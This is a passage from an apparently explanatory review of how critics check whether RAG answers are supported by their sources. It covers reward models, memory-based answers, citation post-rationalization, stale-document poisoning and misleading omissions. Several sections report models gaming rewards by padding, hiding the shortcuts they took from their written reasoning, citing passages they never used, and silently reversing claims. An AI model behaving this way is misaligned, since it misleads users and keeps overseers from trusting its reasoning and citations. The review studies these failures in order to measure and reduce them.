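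These researchers also found that the generator earned extra reward by writing supported sentences that added nothing, such as close repetitions of earlier ones. They now subtract 0.2 from the reward for the first repetition of a sentence, 0.4 for the second and so on, until the reward reaches zero. Removing this penalty lowered the DeepSeek model's share of supported answers by only 1.9 points, so the padding seems to have had a limited effect.

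VERITAS used a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare existing agents, but it scored its own trained agents with the reward model used to train them. The hand-labeled examples came from Search-R1, so they show how well the reward model judged an ordinary agent's reasoning. It could be less accurate on outputs from an agent trained to maximize its score. It is reassuring that rewarding only the link from information to reasoning also raised the score for the link from reasoning to answer from 80.8 to 86.9, although the reward didn't directly encourage this.

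Another experiment is harder to interpret. When Zhou and colleagues applied the information reward from the start of training instead of delaying it, the score for that link was higher (76.6 vs. 69.7) but accuracy was lower (43.3% vs. 44.7%). They call this reward hacking, and it could be, but accuracy was still no lower than Search-R1's 43.1%, and the agent may have been using the passages more. A second judge could have distinguished between these explanations.

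CRAFT has the most useful human check. Two people reviewed 500 outputs from the trained generator and found the reasoning supported by the cited documents in 78.4% of them, compared with 80.0% for the judge. The judge therefore overestimated the pass rate by only 1.6 percentage points, although it passed 25 of the 108 outputs that the people failed. The people did not review outputs from the version trained without the judge's reward. That reward raised the pass rate by two points, which is about as large as the judge's overestimate, so the human check can't confirm the gain. The gain in correct answers is more reliable because it is measured by matching answers to a reference, without the judge.

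With two of the output formats, CRAFT's smallest generator, a 0.5-billion-parameter model, got 0% of the answers right after training, yet the judge passed 84% to 92% of its outputs. Those verdicts may have been correct, because an output that copied a sentence from a document and took its answer from that sentence would pass a check for support, even if the sentence had nothing to do with the question. This is one reason to report correctness alongside faithfulness.

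In Gui and colleagues' study, the share of steps that passed the check rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, but the same model judged the steps and set the rewards. Their math tests are more independent because final answers are easy to check. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the generator trained with FaithRL solved 86.9%, compared with 72.3% for the one trained with GRPO. Without a score for the untrained model, it's unclear whether FaithRL improved the model's math or GRPO made it worse.

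### When training changes only what the model writes

A generator can also avoid a critic's penalty by leaving the penalized step out of its text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

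These figures don't predict what would happen in a RAG system, because they come from a different task and from training that penalized shortcuts rather than rewarding support. But Nie and colleagues' method does penalize unsupported sentences in written reasoning. A generator that confuses the Forth and Tay bridges could avoid that penalty by reading Passage B correctly, or by no longer mentioning the Tay Bridge while still getting its answer from the same confusion.

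Rewarding support offers some protection because it encourages the generator to replace the deleted step with a supported one. A reader can then check the answer against the passages, but the generator may not have used the supported step to reach it. Liu and colleagues therefore claim only that CRAFT's written reasoning is consistent and supported, not that it reveals the model's actual computation.

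A similar shift toward hidden faults appears when models summarize documents with false or socially sensitive claims. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that, on safety-related documents, the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu-3 wrote faithful summaries 90.9% of the time after SFT but only 36.3% after DPO. Summaries that silently reversed the document's claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%, while those that only hedged it rose from 2.3% to 4.9%. This DPO was general preference training and did not reward summaries for being supported by the document.

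A support critic should flag a reversed claim, but a critic that starts from a model with the same kind of preference training may accept it. The critic's training examples would need to include documents whose claims are false.

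## What a check for support cannot show

Even a perfect check for support would show only whether the cited passage supports the claim, not whether the generator got the claim from the passage or whether the passage is true. These three invented answers about the Forth Bridge differ on the last two points, but a support critic should accept all of them.

| What the generator does | Does the passage support the claim? | Did the claim come from the passage? | Is the passage true? |
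|---|---|---|---|
| Reads "1890" in Passage A and cites it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remembers "1890" and cites Passage A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Names Thomas Bouch as the designer, citing an 1878 report that his design will go ahead | Yes | Yes | Not any more |

### Answers that come from memory

The first two answers in the table look identical on the page. To tell such cases apart, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, changed a fact in the passages and asked the question again. On the Forth Bridge example, their method would work like this:

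1. The generator answers "When did the Forth Bridge open?" with "It opened in 1890 [A]".
2. A program replaces 1890 with a false date, say 1861, everywhere in the passages and their titles.
3. The generator answers the same question from the edited passages. If it now gives 1861, the date came from the passage. If it still gives 1890, the date came from memory, because no passage contains it any longer.

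The researchers skipped questions that contained the date and discarded answers that gave neither date. They tested six models on 800 factual questions, with five retrieved passages per question.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
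| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited a passage for nearly every claim, wherever the claim came from, so a citation does not indicate that the generator used the passage.

The rates depend on how far the program moves the date, which is 18 to 40 years in the table. With shifts of 2 to 5 years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, the two models tested that way. A model may be right to reject a wildly wrong date, and Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence. In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B repeated the false date, gave the date it remembered, and wrote that the source seemed wrong. The table counts these answers as passage claims.

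A result of "1861" also does not show whether the date in the original run came from the passage or from the generator's memory. It shows that the generator follows the passage when the two conflict, but in the original run they matched.

### Detecting memory without changing the passages

Asking every question twice takes a lot of computation, so the researchers looked for a signal that takes less. They scored each method by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen memory claim a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen passage claim, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two memory claims have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three passage claims have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The memory claim has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

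| What the method measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's probabilities at the disputed token, with and without the documents | 0.79 |
| The same comparison over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Effect of removing or isolating passages | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether an entailment classifier finds the claim supported | 0.51 |

The best method relies on how much the documents change the model's probabilities. If the model already gives "1890" a high probability without any passages, adding them will hardly change it, and the answer more likely came from memory than from the passages.

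But a model may take a fact from the passage even when it could produce that fact without it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any documents for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of them. On these 220 claims, the AUROC fell to 0.65. The method also requires the disputed token to be specified. When it had to search every number in the answer, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 0.76 to 0.67.

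Whether flagging is worthwhile again depends on how much worse a missed memory claim is than a false flag. If they are equally bad, precision has to exceed 50%, and the highest precision any model reached was 45%. If a missed memory claim is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%. Flagging would then reduce the total harm from both mistakes by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but by less than 8% for each of the other five models.

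### Is support checking structurally blind?

Abbas and colleagues conclude that support checking inherently cannot detect answers from memory, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. Their experiment is a poor test of this because the program had removed the original value from every passage, so a claim from memory could not agree with its citation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the answer's value for 0 of 35 claims from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims that came from passages.

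A competent support checker should therefore have done very well. A program that only searched the cited passage for the date in the answer would have reached an AUROC of about 0.98. The entailment classifier reached 0.53 when given only the cited passage, and on average it rated the memory claims as better supported than the passage claims (0.329 against 0.214). In one case, every passage dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866. The generator wrote 1037 and cited two of those passages, so comparing the dates was enough to find the mismatch.

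The chance-level result is therefore stronger evidence about the classifiers than about support checking. The researchers tried four general entailment models, and none did much better than chance. Kryściński and colleagues' early tests had already shown that training on the task matters a lot, but the researchers did not test a trained critic such as MiniCheck or FaithLens. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also suggests that ordinary tools miss mismatches they should catch. A widely used faithfulness metric flagged only 36.8% of 400 expert-confirmed violations, and answers from memory made up 38% of its misses.

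The structural argument does hold for unedited passages that agree with the generator's memory. A critic given the question, the passages and the answer gets the same input whether the generator took "1890" from the passages or from its memory, so it has to return the same verdict in both cases, however good it is.

This gap does limited harm while the passage is true, because a reader who follows the citation will find the fact there. The harm comes when the documents change, for example when a company updates a policy and the generator keeps repeating the old one from memory. The answer and the passage then no longer match, so a good support critic can catch the error. A team could estimate in advance how often its generator will do this by running the substitution test on a sample of its own questions. The test only works on answers that contain a value a program can replace. About 70%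 of answers in the main experiment had one, compared with only 17% to 22% in two other question sets, one of long explanations and one of lists.

### Citations chosen after the answer

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. For example, a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany might cite a document that gives this fact, which is correct but unfaithful. It might instead cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because the word "Berlin" appears there. A support critic should catch this second citation.

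To test for such word matching, the researchers took a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for RAG, added it to another document, and asked the question again. In the runs where the original statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it.

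Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, reran the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a control. They point out that a raw count can exaggerate the effect, because the model may well cite a document it has already cited even with no planted phrase. Their main measure uses passages the model had retrieved but not cited for the claim, and counts only citations attached to the same claim. By that measure, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on RAGTruth's questions.

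In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

Khan and Bhuyan raise another possible interpretation of the test. The altered passage does contain the claim's words, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explains the result. Either way, the Ledger citation got worse, because four stray words don't establish who played the part.

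Evidence from inside a model also points to word matching. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document or an unrelated one, and copied internal activations from one run into the other. Changing the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question could alone restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model seems to mark a name that has already appeared in the document. The activation at the answer was not among the main influences on the citation, which suggests that answering and citing can run in parallel. The analysis covers one small model and short questions built on a single template.

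Training for correct answers doesn't fix the problem. Khan and Bhuyan compared Search-R1 and two similar agents with the Qwen model that all three were trained from. None cited more faithfully than the Qwen model, and one was three points worse on RAGTruth's questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. But it gave the agents fixed passages, and they had learned to search for their own. The researchers propose planting the phrase during training and penalizing the generator when its citation follows the phrase.

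### False and outdated sources

The 1878 report in the opening table was accurate when it appeared. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how often such outdated documents mislead a generator. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or the rules of online platforms. One example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to federal agencies. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval, then gave the model a document with the old guidance.

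The document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's when the models had no instruction to trust it. An instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Larger models were not reliably safer. In a stress test, a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had gotten right.

A support critic makes this problem worse. It accepts the outdated answer because the document supports it, and flags the answer if the generator gives the current guidance instead. Revising flagged answers, or training the generator on the critic's verdicts, would then push answers toward the outdated guidance.

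Retrieving a current document helps, but an outdated one retrieved with it can still mislead the model. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-70B. Given one current passage and two irrelevant ones, the model answered 93.0% of questions correctly. With one outdated passage added, it answered 80.8% correctly, and its wrong answers rose from 4.3% to 14.6%, even though the prompt included the current date, the date of each document and an instruction to prefer the latest information. In these cases, a method like Jenkins and Cardei's, which collects refuting passages as well as supporting ones, could at least show the reader that the sources conflict.

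A critic also needs to check whether the document still applied on the date of the question. The publication date alone is not enough to establish this. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same document with two different current dates, one before the guidance changed and one after. Changing the date alone had little effect. When the prompt also stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. However, this method requires someone to record the end date. Ranking newer documents higher needs only ordinary dates, but it reduced the share of overturned answers by just 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and wrong dates could make it favor the outdated document.

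Comparing documents with one another often won't reveal that a paper has been retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that about a third of 38,422 retracted papers are in peS2o, a large collection of research papers. For 79% of a sample of 145 of these, nothing else in the collection mentioned the retraction. A critic can't rely on its own memory either. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three models without internet access about 161 prominent retracted articles, and each claimed that more than 80% had not been retracted.

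A lookup in an outside database works much better. OpenAlex, an online index of research, flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers. False claims in unretracted papers or on ordinary websites are harder to catch because no such list exists for them.

### Documents the search never found

A source can be true and still mislead if the search missed the document that would have corrected it. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often this could happen, using a search engine that held both current and old versions of Wikipedia articles. The top five results included a document with the current answer 87.1% of the time and an outdated document 88.4% of the time. When they adjusted the ranking to favor recent documents, the rate for outdated documents fell to 49.5%, but the rate for documents with the current answer also fell, to 70.2%.

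If retrieval misses the current passage and the generator fills the gap from memory, the critic should flag the claim as unsupported. If the generator relies on an outdated passage instead, that passage supports the claim, so the critic has no grounds to flag it. Ouyang and colleagues found that models given only outdated passages often made confident errors, whereas models given neither current nor outdated passages more often abstained.

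A question's wording can also bias the search results. A user who asks "How does shark cartilage stop tumors?" may get mostly pages that assume it does. To counter this, Liu, Yan and colleagues trained a critic to score documents (*Beyond Semantic Relevance*, 2026). They rewrote questions with known answers to include a false assumption or a distraction, such as "Steve Jobs still runs Apple today, who's the CEO?" A document's training score is the share of these rewritten questions that a large model answers correctly after reading it. After training, the system declines to answer when no retrieved document scores above a threshold. The critic can reject weak evidence, but it can't find documents that the search missed.

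In testing, a team can check for missing documents directly. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating language models, compares the retrieved documents with a list of the evidence needed for each question and checks that the needed documents reached the generator's final input. Live questions have no such list, so a system could instead use the generated answer to search for documents that contradict it. For the claim that Bouch designed the Forth Bridge, that search might find Passage B.

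### Misleading answers made of supported sentences

Suppose a passage reports that a drug halved the number of strokes in a trial but doubled the number of deaths from bleeding. A patient asks whether the drug is safe, and the generator answers, "In the trial, the drug halved the number of strokes." The passage fully supports this answer, but the answer is dangerously misleading because it omits the deaths from bleeding.

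No study cited here separately measures how often RAG answers mislead in this way. Journalists working with the EBU (2025), the association of public broadcasters, rated more than 3,000 answers about the news from four AI assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. That figure includes answers with missing context, but also those with inaccuracies, poor sourcing or opinion presented as fact.

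The closest controlled test reorders true statements without omitting any. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to split summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events, and had the model rewrite each shuffled list as a continuous story. In one example, Mike is violent toward Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. If the outing with John comes first, it seems to have provoked Mike's violence.

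AUROC here is the chance that a checker scores the accurate summary above the misleading one. With GPT-4o-mini, a method that split each summary into atomic claims and checked them one by one reached 50.5, almost the same as random guessing. The same model reached 64.2 when it judged the whole text at once. Zheng and colleagues then added a check on the order of events, which beat the existing claim-by-claim methods by more than eight points.

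Much of this failure comes from splitting the text into claims and judging each one separately, which discards the order the text implies. The rewritten story implies a false order, so a reader who compared the whole story with the source would not call it supported. The answer about the drug is a harder case. It implies nothing false about the trial, so a critic could read the whole answer and still find no fault.

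To catch an omission, the critic has to work in the opposite direction, from the passages to the answer. For each important fact in the passages, it would check whether adding that fact would change what the reader concludes. The LiveRAG contest's measure of coverage works in a similar way, but it needs a reference answer, which a live question doesn't have. Misinformation researchers have tried to find omissions without one. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares a news article with related coverage to infer what it left out, and sorts omissions into eight types, such as missing background, missing comparisons and understated risks. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) goes further and writes out the missing fact. In RAG, the retrieved passages could take the place of the related coverage. The critic could then easily find the missing bleeding deaths, as long as the search had returned the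 passage that mentions them.
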